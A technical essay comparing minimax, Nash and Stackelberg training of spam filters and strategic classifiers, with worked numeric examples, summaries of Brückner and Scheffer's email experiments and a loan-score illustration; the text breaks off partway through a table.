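A minimax learner that uses 1.5 as the limit for all mail must allow for spam scores as low as 1.5 and legitimate scores as high as 2.5. If t is 1.5 or lower, the filter catches all the spam, but in the worst case it also blocks all the legitimate mail. If t is above 2.5, all the legitimate mail gets through, but in the worst case so does all the spam. Between these values, the filter can get everything wrong. In the worst case, the filter therefore misclassifies at least half the mail at any threshold, and blocking everything is as good as any other policy.

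If each sender only wants delivery, any threshold t above 1 and up to 1.5 classifies all mail correctly. Legitimate mail with a score of 1 passes unchanged. A spammer would have to lower a message's score by more than 1.5 to get below t, and delivery is not worth that large a change.

| Threshold t | Errors if all mail may move against the learner | Errors if only spam may move | Errors if every sender wants delivery |
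|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 or lower | half | half | half |
| above −0.5, up to 1 | half | half | none |
| above 1, up to 1.5 | half | none | none |
| above 1.5, up to 2.5 | all | half | half |
| above 2.5 | half | half | half |

The third column also uses minimax training but holds legitimate mail fixed. It gives the thresholds between 1 and 1.5, so the whole gap in this example comes from treating honest senders as hostile. A learner can close the gap by assuming that legitimate mail does not change, as Dalvi and colleagues did in 2004. The last column also includes thresholds between −0.5 and 1, but only under the assumption that honest senders will reword their mail to get it through.

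The non-zero-sum game predicts little change to legitimate mail, so holding that mail fixed is a close approximation. Brückner and Scheffer started with real email and counted the words that the modelled sender changed in their Stackelberg game with logistic loss. With ρ_G = 16, the sender added or deleted about 21.5 words per spam message and 0.6 per legitimate message, although both kinds had the same cost factors.

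### One spam message and four filters

Even when all the mail is spam, the solutions can differ. Take a single spam message with one feature, which starts at x = 1 and which the sender moves to ẋ. The filter has one weight w, and the learner wants the score w·ẋ to be 1. The costs are

θ_L = ½(w·ẋ − 1)² + 0.375·w²

θ_G = w·ẋ + ½(ẋ − 1)².

The generator has the linear loss. Setting the derivative of θ_G with respect to ẋ to zero gives its best response, ẋ = 1 − w. A larger weight w makes the generator move the message further.

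The learner takes ẋ as given, and its best response is w = ẋ/(ẋ² + 0.75). Substituting ẋ = 1 − w gives w³ − 2w² + 2.75w − 1 = 0, which factorises into (w − 0.5)(w² − 1.5w + 2) = 0. The second factor has no real root, so the only Nash equilibrium is w = 0.5 and ẋ = 0.5.

In the **Stackelberg** solution, the learner puts the generator's response into its own cost function and minimises ½(w(1 − w) − 1)² + 0.375·w². The derivative is zero when 2w³ − 3w² + 3.75w − 1 = 0, which gives w ≈ 0.337.

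**Minimax training with the same movement cost** assumes a generator whose payoff is the learner's prediction loss minus the movement cost. This generator maximises ½(w·ẋ − 1)² − ½(ẋ − 1)². For weights between 0 and 1, it chooses ẋ = 1/(1 + w), so the learner minimises ½(1 − w)/(1 + w) + 0.375·w². The minimum satisfies w(1 + w)² = 4/3, which gives w ≈ 0.553.

**No generator.** A learner that expects the message to stay at 1 minimises ½(w − 1)² + 0.375·w² and chooses w ≈ 0.571.

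The following table compares what each learner plans for with what happens when the real generator responds to its filter.

| Filter | w | ẋ, planned | Learner's cost, planned | ẋ, actual | Learner's cost, actual | Generator's cost, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg | 0.337 | 0.663 | 0.344 | 0.663 | 0.344 | 0.280 |
| Nash | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Minimax with movement cost | 0.553 | 0.644 | 0.322 | 0.447 | 0.398 | 0.400 |
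| No generator | 0.571 | 1.000 | 0.214 | 0.429 | 0.408 | 0.408 |

Compared with ignoring the generator, the best commitment reduces the learner's loss by 0.063. The Nash filter achieves about half of this reduction and the minimax filter about 15%. The minimax filter does worse because minimax training assumes the wrong value for the generator's gain from a lower score. The real generator gains 1 from each unit of reduction, while the assumed generator gains 1 minus the current score. That gain is 0.644 at the point where the assumed generator stops, so it moves the message by 0.356, compared with 0.553 for the real generator.

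The Stackelberg weight is lower than the Nash weight because the committed learner takes the generator's reaction into account. At w = 0.5, a small cut in the weight has almost no direct effect on the learner's cost, but it makes the generator move the message less. Reducing w by 0.01 therefore lowers the learner's cost by almost 0.004. The generator's cost also falls, from 0.375 at the Nash equilibrium to 0.280 at the Stackelberg equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, no change of outcome can help both players.

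The uniqueness theorem of Brückner and colleagues guarantees a single equilibrium when the two losses have equal curvature and the theorem's other conditions hold. The example also shows that equal curvature is not necessary for uniqueness. The learner's loss has a second derivative of 1 in the score and the generator's has a second derivative of 0, yet there is only one equilibrium.

### Costs that only one player bears

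Costs that only one player bears do not prevent a game from having the same Nash equilibria as a zero-sum game. To see why, suppose the costs have the form

θ_L = A(w, Ẋ) + B(w)

θ_G = −A(w, Ẋ) + C(Ẋ).

A is the loss that the players fight over, B is the learner's penalty on large weights and C is the generator's movement cost. Let S = A + B − C. A *saddle point* of S is a pair (w, Ẋ) at which w minimises S for the given Ẋ, and Ẋ maximises S for the given w. The Nash equilibria of the game are exactly the saddle points of S, for the following reasons:

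1. When Ẋ is fixed, C(Ẋ) is a constant. The same w therefore minimises A + B and S.
2. When w is fixed, B(w) is a constant. Minimising −A + C is the same as maximising A − C, so the same Ẋ minimises the generator's cost and maximises S.

Each player has the same best responses in both games, so the games have the same equilibria. At a saddle point, w also minimises the largest value that S can reach, so it solves the penalised minimax problem used in the example. If the generator's loss were the opposite of the learner's, w ≈ 0.553 would be the Nash filter. Private costs alone do not make the Nash solution differ from a minimax solution that subtracts the movement cost.

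Multiple equilibria are also less of a danger in minimax training than in the newsletter game, because if the learner plays its strategy from one saddle point and the data generator plays its strategy from another, the resulting pair is still a saddle point.

The proof relies on the fact that a player's best responses stay the same when their cost changes by a term that depends only on the opponent's action. Two games that differ only by such terms are *strategically equivalent*. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (2024) credits Moulin and Vial with introducing strategic equivalence for two-player games in 1978 and using it to characterise the games that are equivalent to a zero-sum game. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) calls these games "zero-sum equivalent". In the prediction game above, subtracting C from the learner's cost and B from the generator's makes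 the two costs exact opposites.

Few of the prediction games in the literature pass this test. Multiplying a player's cost by a positive number k does not affect its choices either, so a game passes if θ_L + k·θ_G splits into a function of w plus a function of Ẋ for some k. The penalties always split this way. The losses depend on the scores w·ẋ_i, which are all zero if w = 0 or if every ẋ_i is zero. If the combined losses split, setting w = 0 shows that the part depending on Ẋ is constant, and setting every ẋ_i to zero shows the same for the part depending on w. The combined loss on each message must then be constant, so the players' weighted losses must be exact opposites up to the factor k and an added constant.

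This condition fails for legitimate mail that both players want delivered whenever the sender can change that mail. It also fails for the spam losses in Nash logistic regression and for the losses in the one-message example, where the term ½w²ẋ² remains for every k. Different cost factors alone break the equivalence, even if the loss functions are opposites. These games may still share a solution with some minimax problem, but the equivalence does not guarantee it.

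The equivalence does not extend to a learner that commits first, because only the penalised minimax learner counts the generator's expense C as a gain. In the one-message example with exactly opposite losses, the best weight to commit to is w ≈ 0.443, which gives the learner an objective value of 0.314. The minimax weight of 0.553 gives it a worse value, 0.322, and raises the attacker's movement expense from 0.047 to 0.063.

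The learner's penalty B has no such effect, because it is constant for a generator that has already seen the filter. If C is zero, or if a fixed limit on the generator's moves replaces it, the Stackelberg problem is ordinary minimax training. Fiez and colleagues observe that many adversarial learning methods are non-zero-sum because their designers add regularisation or other useful terms to the players' costs. Whether such a term matters to a leader depends on which player's cost contains it.

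### An intrusion game that is almost zero-sum

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, study a detection problem that has this structure. With probability p an agent is an attacker, and otherwise it is an ordinary user whose behaviour is random and does not react to the classifier. The attacker chooses a pattern of behaviour v, such as a sequence of network connections. It receives a reward R(v), and it pays a penalty d if the learner flags the pattern. The learner loses R(v), gains d from a detection and pays f for each false alarm. After division by p, its expected cost is

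R(v) − d·[v is flagged] + ((1 − p)/p)·f·(share of ordinary users flagged),

where the bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The first two terms are exactly the attacker's payoff. The false-alarm term depends only on the classifier, so it plays the part of B. The game is non-zero-sum, but it has the same best responses as a zero-sum game.

Both players usually randomise in this model, because an attacker that knew the exact classifier could choose a pattern that escapes detection, and a learner that knew the attacker's pattern could always flag it. Suppose half the agents are attackers, d = 4 and f = 10. A mild attack earns 1 and a severe one earns 3. Of the ordinary users, 80% behave like mild attackers and 20% like severe ones.

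At equilibrium, the learner flags the severe pattern half the time and never flags the mild one. Both attacks then give the attacker an average payoff of 1. The attacker chooses each attack half the time, which makes the learner indifferent between flagging the severe pattern and not flagging it. Flagging reduces the learner's loss by 4 × ½ = 2 through detections and increases it by 10 × 0.2 = 2 through false alarms. The learner's total loss is 2 whichever attack the attacker chooses.

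Dritsoula and colleagues prove that this protection is general. The learner's equilibrium strategy minimises its worst-case expected cost, and this cost is the same in every equilibrium, although the attacker's payoff may vary. They also show that the learner loses nothing by considering only classifiers that flag every pattern with a reward above some threshold. With 20 patterns, this reduces the number of classifiers from 1,048,576 to 21. The attacker imitates ordinary users in that, among the patterns that the learner flags only sometimes, it chooses each one in proportion to how often ordinary users show it.

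A change in payoffs can make the Nash and minimax strategies differ without changing the equilibrium. Dritsoula and colleagues note that an attack may harm the learner more or less than it benefits the attacker. Because this difference depends only on the attacker's action, it does not change the equilibrium strategies, but it can change the minimax strategy. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) makes the same point about games in general. Strategically equivalent games have the same Nash equilibria, but the strategies that protect a player against the worst case may differ.

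Suppose the severe attack causes the learner a loss of 9 instead of 3, while the attacker still earns 3. The equilibrium strategies don't change, but the learner's expected loss rises to 5, and it would be 8 against an attacker who always chose the severe attack. A minimax learner now flags the severe pattern every time, which limits its loss to 7. An attacker who responds to this classifier switches to the mild attack, because a severe one would lose it 1 on average, and the learner's actual loss is 3. Minimax does better than the Nash equilibrium here because the minimax learner takes the damage of 9 into account, whereas the Nash learner treats the attacker's choice as given and so has no reason to deter the severe attack. The best commitment is to flag the severe pattern slightly more than half the time, which is enough to deter the severe attack and keeps the learner's loss only a little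 above 2.

Dritsoula and colleagues say that their model does not fit spam filtering, because their attacker keeps its reward even after detection. That assumption is reasonable for a malicious app that earns money until the store removes it, but a blocked advertisement earns nothing. The equivalence to a zero-sum game could still hold if detection removed the reward, but only if the provider lost exactly as much from delivered spam as the spammer gained, which is unlikely. Their threshold rule also requires the same detection penalty for every attack, and losing the reward on detection would make the penalty larger for more profitable attacks.

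### When minimax training is cautious

Minimax training's guarantee to the learner holds only if the generator stays within the allowed set of moves. The size of that set also determines whether the filter is too pessimistic. In the one-message example, suppose the learner prepares for any move of up to r. For r between 0 and 1, the worst move takes the message to 1 − r, and the learner's best weight is (1 − r)/((1 − r)² + 0.75).

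| Largest move prepared for, r | w | Guaranteed cost | Real generator's move | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.571 | 0.408 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| 0.75 | 0.308 | 0.462 | 0.308 | 0.345 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |

With r = 0.25 the set is too small to contain the real generator's move, so the guarantee does not apply. With r = 1 the learner is trained against a generator that can erase the feature completely, so it stops using the feature and does worse than if it had ignored the generator. With r = 0.75 the guaranteed cost of 0.462 is pessimistic, but the filter's actual cost is within 0.002 of the best commitment's.

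With r = 0.5 the minimax filter is the Nash filter. This follows from a more general argument about games in which only spam can change, the sender always wants a lower score and the learner's loss rises as the score of spam falls. Let (w*, Ẋ*) be a Nash equilibrium of such a game with a squared-distance movement cost. The sender moves each message in the direction opposite to w*, which lowers the score fastest. Among all moves of the same length or shorter, this is also the one that hurts the learner most. Now let M(w) be the learner's worst-case cost when each message can move no further than it does at the equilibrium. Then, for every w,

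M(w*) = θ_L(w*, Ẋ*) ≤ θ_L(w, Ẋ*) ≤ M(w).

So w* is also a minimax filter. (The squared loss in the example rises again for scores above 1, but no allowed move reaches such a score at w = 0.5.) The argument fails if legitimate mail can move, because the sender then moves it in the direction that helps the learner.

This result weakens the objection that minimax training is inherently too pessimistic about spammers, because with the right limits it gives the same filter as the Nash game. These limits are the distances that spammers move at equilibrium, so a learner needs either the spammers' costs or good data on past changes to find them. Setting the limits from observed campaigns may be easier than estimating a spammer's profits, but spammers may move further against a new filter than they did against an old one.

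Replacing the fixed limit with a movement cost weakens the guarantee, although Brückner and Scheffer present the two versions of the worst-case attacker as equivalent. The penalised minimax filter in the example has a worst-case value of 0.259 after the attacker's movement cost is subtracted. The learner's cost is therefore only certain to stay below 0.259 plus the real generator's movement cost. That generator moves by 0.553, which makes the bound 0.411. The learner's actual cost of 0.398 is within this bound but well above the 0.322 it planned for. A zero-sum generator is the most harmful among those with the same limits, but a generator with a different loss can do more harm if it accepts the higher movement cost of larger moves.

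An equilibrium filter has a different weakness, which is that an attacker can sometimes increase the defender's loss without losing anything itself. Loiseau's monitoring game illustrates this. Suppose the defender gains 2 from detecting an attack, loses 6 from a missed attack and loses 2 from a false alarm. The attacker gains 1 from an undetected attack and loses 3 from a detected one. At the Nash equilibrium, the defender monitors 25% of the time, the attacker attacks 20% of the time, and the defender's expected loss is 1.2. This monitoring rate makes the attacker indifferent between attacking and not attacking, so it loses nothing by attacking every time, which would raise the defender's expected loss to 4. If the defender instead monitors 60% of the time, its expected loss is 1.2 whatever the attacker does.

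The minimax strategy guarantees the defender its equilibrium cost, while the Nash strategy achieves that cost only if the attacker also plays its equilibrium strategy. John Harsanyi called games "unprofitable" when both players can guarantee their equilibrium payoffs by playing minimax strategies. Hargreaves Heap and Seven quote Robert Aumann's remark that in such games "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies". A defender that can commit to a visible rate of monitoring can do better than with either strategy. If it monitors slightly more than 25% of the time, the attacker does better by not attacking, and the defender's cost falls to about 0.5.

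Hargreaves Heap and Seven also construct games in which both players do strictly better by maximising their own worst-case payoffs than at any Nash equilibrium. In one such game, with three actions per player, players who do this receive 6.125 on average, compared with 5.75 at the only equilibrium. They prove that the advantage survives small changes to the payoffs, so such games are not isolated cases. It cannot occur when each player has only two actions. The result has little direct bearing on spam filtering, because both players have to use the worst-case rule and a profit-seeking spammer has no particular reason to do so. But it shows that the equilibrium strategy is not always better than the worst-case one in non-zero-sum games.

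## What the spam-filter experiments found

Brückner and Scheffer tested the Stackelberg game on real email in 2011, and Brückner and colleagues tested the Nash game in 2012. Their filters were linear models whose only input was which words a message contained, and most were trained on only 400 messages. The filters are now obsolete, but the two studies compare ordinary, worst-case and non-zero-sum training on the same email.

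### Four corpora and one test

Both studies used four collections of email in order of date.

| Corpus | Messages | Distinct terms | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 169,612 | 541,713 | June 2007 – April 2010 |
| Mailing lists, with spam from a spam trap | 128,117 | 266,378 | April 1999 – May 2006 |
| The researchers' own mail and newsletters | 108,178 | 582,100 | August 2005 – March 2010 |
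| TREC 2007, a public test collection | 75,496 | 214,839 | April – July 2007 |

The researchers trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn at random from the oldest few thousand. They divided the later mail into 20 consecutive periods and measured how well the filter did in each. They repeated the draw 20 times, so every method had 20 results per period, and compared the methods with paired t-tests. A difference significant at the 5% level counted as a win for the better method. Any two methods were compared 80 times, and the comparisons missing from the win and loss counts below showed no significant difference.

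These 80 results are not independent, because the same 20 filters were used in every period of a corpus. The counts also don't show how large the differences were.

The experiments scored filters by F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of blocked messages that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that the filter blocks). This measure treats blocking a legitimate message and missing a spam message as equally bad. Suppose 700 of 1,000 messages are spam. A filter that misses 40 spam messages and delivers all legitimate mail has an F-measure of 0.971. A filter that catches all the spam but blocks 39 of the 300 legitimate messages scores slightly higher, at 0.973, although most providers would find it unusable.

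### A simulated spammer

Before turning to later mail, Brückner and colleagues tested the Nash filters against a generator that does what the theory predicts. The learner and the generator each received their own sample of 400 old messages. The generator computed its equilibrium changes and applied them to its sample, and the researchers measured each filter on the sample with and without the changes. These are the average F-measures over 100 repetitions:

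| Corpus | Logistic regression, mail unchanged | Logistic regression, mail changed | Nash logistic regression, mail unchanged | Nash logistic regression, mail changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 0.957 | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.903 | 0.944 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.955 | 0.979 | 0.961 |

On the provider's corpus, the Nash filter performs equally well with or without an attack, but choosing it lowers the F-measure by 0.033 if there is no attack and raises it by only 0.013 if there is one. A provider that wants the highest average F-measure should therefore choose it only if it thinks an attack is more than about 72% likely. On the mailing-list corpus the threshold is 14%, because the Nash filter loses almost nothing there without an attack. The Nash support vector machine had a smaller loss on the provider's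 corpus, 0.016 without an attack, and gained almost as much with one, 0.011.

This test favours the Nash filters, since they face exactly the opponent they were built for. It also helps logistic regression in one respect, because the generator's changes are its best response to the equilibrium filter. A spammer who knew that the provider used ordinary logistic regression could have found changes that were more profitable and probably more damaging.

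### Later mail

On the real mail of later periods, the Nash filters won most of their comparisons in 2012. The table gives wins and losses.

| | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Worst-case classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash logistic regression | 59–5 | 57–8 | 57–5 |
| Nash support vector machine | 71–2 | 65–2 | 57–3 |

The worst-case classifier is the support vector machine for invariances. Brückner and colleagues also tested a support vector machine with the trigonometric loss but without a generator. It lost to the Nash support vector machine 2–74, so the trigonometric loss doesn't explain the Nash filter's success.

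In the 2011 study, the Stackelberg model with logistic loss beat the one with worst-case loss 48–9, ordinary logistic regression 57–5, and the ordinary support vector machine 69–6. It beat Nash logistic regression only 16–14, which is too close to show that either order of moves describes spam better. Nash logistic regression had a stronger record than the Stackelberg model against most of the other methods, including 72–0 against each of the two ordinary ones.

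The advantage was greatest on the provider's corpus and slight on TREC 2007. The researchers attribute the slight advantage to TREC covering only three months, so that its early and late messages hardly differ. This pattern fits the theory, but any method that copes well with change would also be expected to produce it, whatever caused the change.

Some of the advantage may come from blocking more mail rather than from modelling the spammer's strategy. The filters learned from equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages, but Brückner reports that 65% to 77% of the mail in the corpora was spam. If the share is 70%, a logistic filter trained on equal numbers should add log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, to every score to correct for the difference. Rota Bulò and colleagues observe that training against a simulated spammer mainly shifts a linear filter's boundary towards legitimate mail, which similarly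 makes the filter block more. Neither study included an ordinary filter with a lower threshold, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from this shift alone.

### Two papers, two rankings

Several methods appear in both studies, with conflicting results. The right-hand column of the next table combines results from the 2012 paper and Brückner's thesis of the same year, which compares the Stackelberg models with the 2012 versions of the other filters.

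| Comparison | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case classifier v. support vector machine | 64–2 | 20–30 |
| Logistic regression v. support vector machine | 44–6 | 2–40 |
| Nash logistic regression v. logistic regression | 72–0 | 59–5 |
| Nash logistic regression v. worst-case classifier | 40–6 | 57–5 |
| Stackelberg, logistic loss v. worst-case classifier | 30–18 | 56–1 |
| Stackelberg, worst-case loss v. worst-case classifier | 10–39 | 36–24 |

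In 2011 the worst-case classifier assumed an attacker who could rescale features, while in 2012 it assumed one who could remove up to 25 words from each spam message. This change may explain why the classifier did worse in 2012. It can't explain why logistic regression and the ordinary support vector machine swapped places, because neither of them models an attacker.

Tuning is a more likely cause. In 2011 Brückner and Scheffer chose each method's regularisation parameters by cross-validation within its 400 training messages, all from the oldest mail. In 2012 Brückner and colleagues used somewhat newer mail to choose the limit of 25 words and to set ρ_G to 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash support vector machine. That mail turned out to contain almost no information about ρ_G, however. A filter tuned on mail from the same period as its training data can rely too heavily on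 words that later go out of use, and this may affect the two ordinary methods to different degrees.

The thesis supports the idea that the ordinary filters changed and the Stackelberg filters did not. Its results for the three Stackelberg models against each other are identical to those in the 2011 paper, while its results for the ordinary filters against each other are identical to those in the 2012 paper. But the thesis describes the tuning in the same words as the 2011 paper, so the published descriptions do not show what was different.

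The direction of some results is more reliable than their size. Nash logistic regression and the Stackelberg model with logistic loss beat both ordinary filters and the worst-case classifier in both years. Their margin over the worst-case classifier was a modest 30–18 in one comparison and a lopsided 56–1 in another, depending on details that the researchers did not set out to study. It remains unclear whether worst-case training is any better than ordinary training, because the two studies found opposite results for the support vector machine.

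### What the modelled senders changed

Brückner and colleagues also counted the words that the generator added and deleted at equilibrium. The table gives the average total per message for Nash logistic regression.

| Corpus | Changes per spam message | Changes per legitimate message |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | 53.7 | 1.7 |
| Mailing lists | 19.5 | 0.7 |
| Private | 35.5 | 0.6 |
| TREC 2007 | 26.4 | 0.4 |

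As in the Stackelberg game, legitimate mail hardly changes. The totals add up fractions of words, so a total of 53.7 does not mean that 54 words were edited. The amounts also vary between corpora even when ρ_G is the same, which Brückner attributes to differences in the learner's ρ_L.

The comparisons with worst-case training can't separate the effect of the spammer's goal from the effect of the changes the spammer was allowed to make. The worst-case attacker of 2012 deleted about 25 words per spam message and added none, whereas the Nash generator both deleted and added words. Real spammers had been adding innocent words for years, so the Nash filter may have won because it was trained against additions rather than because its model of the spammer had a more realistic goal. The Stackelberg model with worst-case loss allows additions, but it also assumes that honest senders change their mail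 to get it blocked. Neither study included a worst-case attacker that could make the same changes to spam as the Nash generator but couldn't alter legitimate mail.

### More mail, smaller gains

The researchers trained filters on 50 to 3,200 messages from the provider's corpus to see how the amount of training data affected the results. The game-based filters, except the Stackelberg model with worst-case loss, significantly outperformed the ordinary ones, especially on small samples. The gap narrowed as the samples grew, and the Nash filters took up to 150 times as long to train. The Stackelberg model with linear loss was the fastest game-based method in the 2011 study.

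The games helped most where data was scarce, which is a problem for practical use. Brückner notes that providers build their filters from millions of messages, and that not all of his methods could handle that many directly. The experiments used far fewer messages than a large provider has. The filters were also never retrained, even on the mailing-list corpus, where the last test messages arrived about seven years after the first training messages. A provider that retrained every week would have less outdated filters and might gain less from a game.

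### Tests by other researchers

In 2016, Rota Bulò and colleagues tested the Nash support vector machine and the worst-case classifier in a different way. They used the TREC 2007 corpus, with 1,000 training messages from the first 5,000 and about 2,000 test messages from the next 5,000. At a steady rate, those 10,000 messages cover about 12 days, so the experiment did not test change over time. It tested the methods against the same kind of simulated attacker as in their digit tests, which could add or remove a limited number of words in each spam message. The researchers tuned every method for the best average performance across attacks of different strengths.

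Without an attack, all the filters did well. Under attack, the Nash support vector machine was no more secure than an ordinary one, while the worst-case classifier and the randomised Nash filter were both more secure. Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute this to the two robust filters spreading their weights more evenly over the words, so that the attacker had to change more words to lower the score by the same amount. The filters ranked in much the same order on malware in PDF files, where the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. On these files, however, the robust filters' greater security came with slightly lower detection when nobody attacked.

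This reverses the 2012 result, in which the Nash support vector machine beat the worst-case classifier 57–3. The two findings are compatible because the filters faced mail that spammers had actually sent in 2012 and a simulated worst-case attacker in 2016. A provider that fears such an attacker has little reason to prefer the deterministic Nash filter. Tests by Benfield and colleagues on dated email and reviews were also less favourable to the 2011 Stackelberg model.

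Other spam studies also simulated their attackers. *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* (2018) trained a filter on three quarters of 4,601 emails and altered the rest by solving the attacker's problem for each message. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) generated messages to get past several kinds of filter. Such tests measure what an attack could do but can't show which attacks spammers would choose.

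### Do spammers behave like the generator?

The 2011 and 2012 studies used real mail, but they can't answer this question either. The spammers wrote that mail to get past the filters in use at the time and never saw the filters in the experiments. The studies therefore measure how well a filter from an earlier period handles later changes that it didn't cause. Testing the equilibrium would require deploying the filter and observing how senders react to it.

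Spam also changes for reasons unrelated to filters. *"In vivo" spam filtering* distinguishes the arms race between spammers and filters from changes in fashion, as new products and scams come and go. Brückner found signs of such changes in fashion when he tested the covariate-shift case, in which the learner sees the later mail before it trains. This learner gave more weight to old messages that resembled the new ones, but the weighting brought significant improvement only on the mailing-list corpus. He suspects that training on old spam for watches does little to help a filter recognize new spam for drugs. If he is right, much of the later spam was new, whereas the game assumes that it is a reworded version of the old spam.

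Some evidence suggests that spam moves in the predicted direction. *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012) tracked spam over time, using messages from the same spam trap that supplied the mailing-list corpus, and found that its features moved almost continuously towards those of legitimate mail. This does not favour the non-zero-sum model over the worst-case one, because a spammer seeking profit and one seeking only to harm the provider would both produce this pattern.

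The experiments also did not test the cost factors, because every message had the weight 1/n. They covered only spam, and Brückner names network intrusion and credit-card fraud as the next candidates, since experts in those fields may know which changes are likely. The hosting company STRATO financed his doctorate through a joint project on spam filtering, but his thesis does not report a live trial.

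## People who want a favourable decision: strategic classification

Many people who change their data in response to a classifier are loan applicants, job seekers or prospective students rather than attackers. They want a favourable decision, and many of them deserve one. *Strategic classification* studies prediction games in which people alter their own features, at a cost, to get the decision they want. Most recent work starts from the model that Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) set out in *Strategic Classification*. Their opening example is a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their homes, which predicts success. Once parents know this, they can buy "an attic full of unread books", and the number no longer predicts success.

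### The model

The learner publishes a classifier f, which gives +1 to people it accepts and −1 to people it rejects. (In the spam game, by contrast, a positive score meant a blocked message.) A person with features x and true label y sees f and presents features ẋ, at cost c(x, ẋ). The person's payoff is f(ẋ) − c(x, ẋ). The learner's payoff is the share of people for whom f(ẋ) = y.

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so someone the classifier would reject changes their features only if they can get accepted at a cost of less than 2, and they choose the lowest-cost change that works. Someone it already accepts has no reason to change. The learner commits first and has to anticipate these changes, as in the Stackelberg game.

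The game still has a single opponent, called Contestant, who chooses moves for the whole population. Contestant's payoff is the average of the individual payoffs, so the best plan is the one people would choose if each decided alone. Qualified and unqualified people gain equally from acceptance, just as all senders in Nash logistic regression gain from delivery. The main difference is that the gain is now all or nothing. In the spam game, every reduction in the score helped the sender a little, so every message moved. Here, most people do nothing, and those who move go just far enough to be accepted.

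The learner's problem is easy when the cost is *separable*, for example when c(x, ẋ) = max{0, g(ẋ) − g(x)} for some function g. In the school example, g is the price of all the books in the house, and parents pay only for the extra ones. Whatever classifier the school publishes, the pupils who get in are those whose g is less than 2 below the lowest accepted value. The school can therefore use a cut-off on g without losing accuracy, and only has to find the best one. Hardt and colleagues prove that this comes close to the highest achievable accuracy, even if the true labels follow a rule that is computationally hard to learn. That accuracy may still be low, because no classifier can separate qualified and unqualified people who have the same value of g. For general costs, including ordinary distances, finding a classifier very close to the best one is NP-hard.

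They also tested the method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using an assumed cost function. The method beat an ordinary support vector machine even when there was little gaming and the cost function was partly wrong.

### A loan score under four assumptions

Suppose a bank knows that applicants whose original credit score is above 600 will repay and the rest will not. A loan is worth 2 to each applicant. Raising a score by one point costs 0.04 and does not make anyone more likely to repay. Applicants will therefore raise their scores by up to 50 points if that gets them a loan, so the bank accepts everyone whose original score is less than 50 points below the cut-off. A cut-off of 650 accepts exactly the applicants who will repay.

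The bank finds this cut-off only if it correctly assumes what applicants want. The table shows the cut-off that minimises the bank's expected errors under each assumption.

| The bank assumes that | Cut-off | Errors expected | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody moves | 600 | 0 | 50 |
| everyone moves up to 50 points against the bank | 550 | 100 | 100 |
| only unqualified applicants move | 600 | 50 | 50 |
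| everyone wants a loan | 650 | 0 | 0 |

Minimax training, in the second row, does worse than ignoring the applicants' behaviour altogether. It rules out a cut-off of 650 because the 200 qualified applicants between 600 and 700 could lower their scores and be turned down, although none of them would. The more qualified applicants there are near the boundary, the lower the bank sets its cut-off to guard against this. The lower cut-off lets in unqualified applicants, who really would change their scores to be accepted.

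Holding legitimate mail fixed was enough to repair minimax training in the spam example, but the third row shows that the same approach is insufficient here. A cut-off of 650 works for the bank only because qualified applicants will also make the effort to reach it.

Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, describe the same asymmetry, in which unqualified users act against the system while qualified users cooperate with it. They also measured how much accuracy worst-case training loses when no opponent appears. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, a network trained this way classified 79.8% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 93.1% for a network trained normally.

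With the cut-off at 650, the 100 qualified applicants between 600 and 650 each have to pay up to 2, and 1 on average, for a favourable decision they deserved anyway. The bank's payoff does not include this cost.

### Is this a zero-sum game?

The payoffs in the 2015 definition are not zero-sum, although Benfield and colleagues list the model among zero-sum approaches in their 2024 review of earlier work. For an applicant who changes nothing, the payoffs are as follows.

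| Applicant | Decision | Learner's payoff | Applicant's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | accepted | 1 | 1 |
| Qualified | rejected | 0 | −1 |
| Unqualified | accepted | 0 | 1 |
| Unqualified | rejected | 1 | −1 |

Both players want a qualified applicant to be accepted. Hardt and colleagues say that zero-sum games are "not very applicable" to their problem, because a good student getting into a good college is a success for both sides.

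The model is also not strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. For unqualified applicants, the learner's payoff plus half the applicant's is always ½, apart from the movement cost. For qualified applicants, the two payoffs rise together, so no positive weighting makes their sum constant. Calling the game zero-sum would be defensible only if no applicants were qualified.

### From opposed to shared interests

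In *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) describe different kinds of users with one model. Each user has private information z, which the classifier never receives, and chooses the features that maximise a perceived benefit minus the movement cost. The benefit can depend on z in any way, so the model also covers users who misjudge the classifier or learn about it from a few examples.

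In the simplest cases, z is the decision the user wants. If z is always +1, this is the 2015 model. If z = −y, users want the classifier to be wrong, which is the assumption behind minimax training. If z = y, they want it to be right, as when a shopper gains from a recommendation system's accurate predictions.

For a linear classifier with weights w, and a cost equal to the distance moved, users will move up to 2 units. This changes their score by up to 2‖w‖ in the direction they want. Levanon and Rosenfeld build that shift into the hinge loss, which becomes

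max{0, 1 − y·(w·x + 2z‖w‖)}.

The next table shows the margin y·(w·x) that a user's original features need for this loss to be zero.

| Users want | Margin if y = +1 | Margin if y = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| a wrong decision | 1 + 2‖w‖ | 1 + 2‖w‖ |
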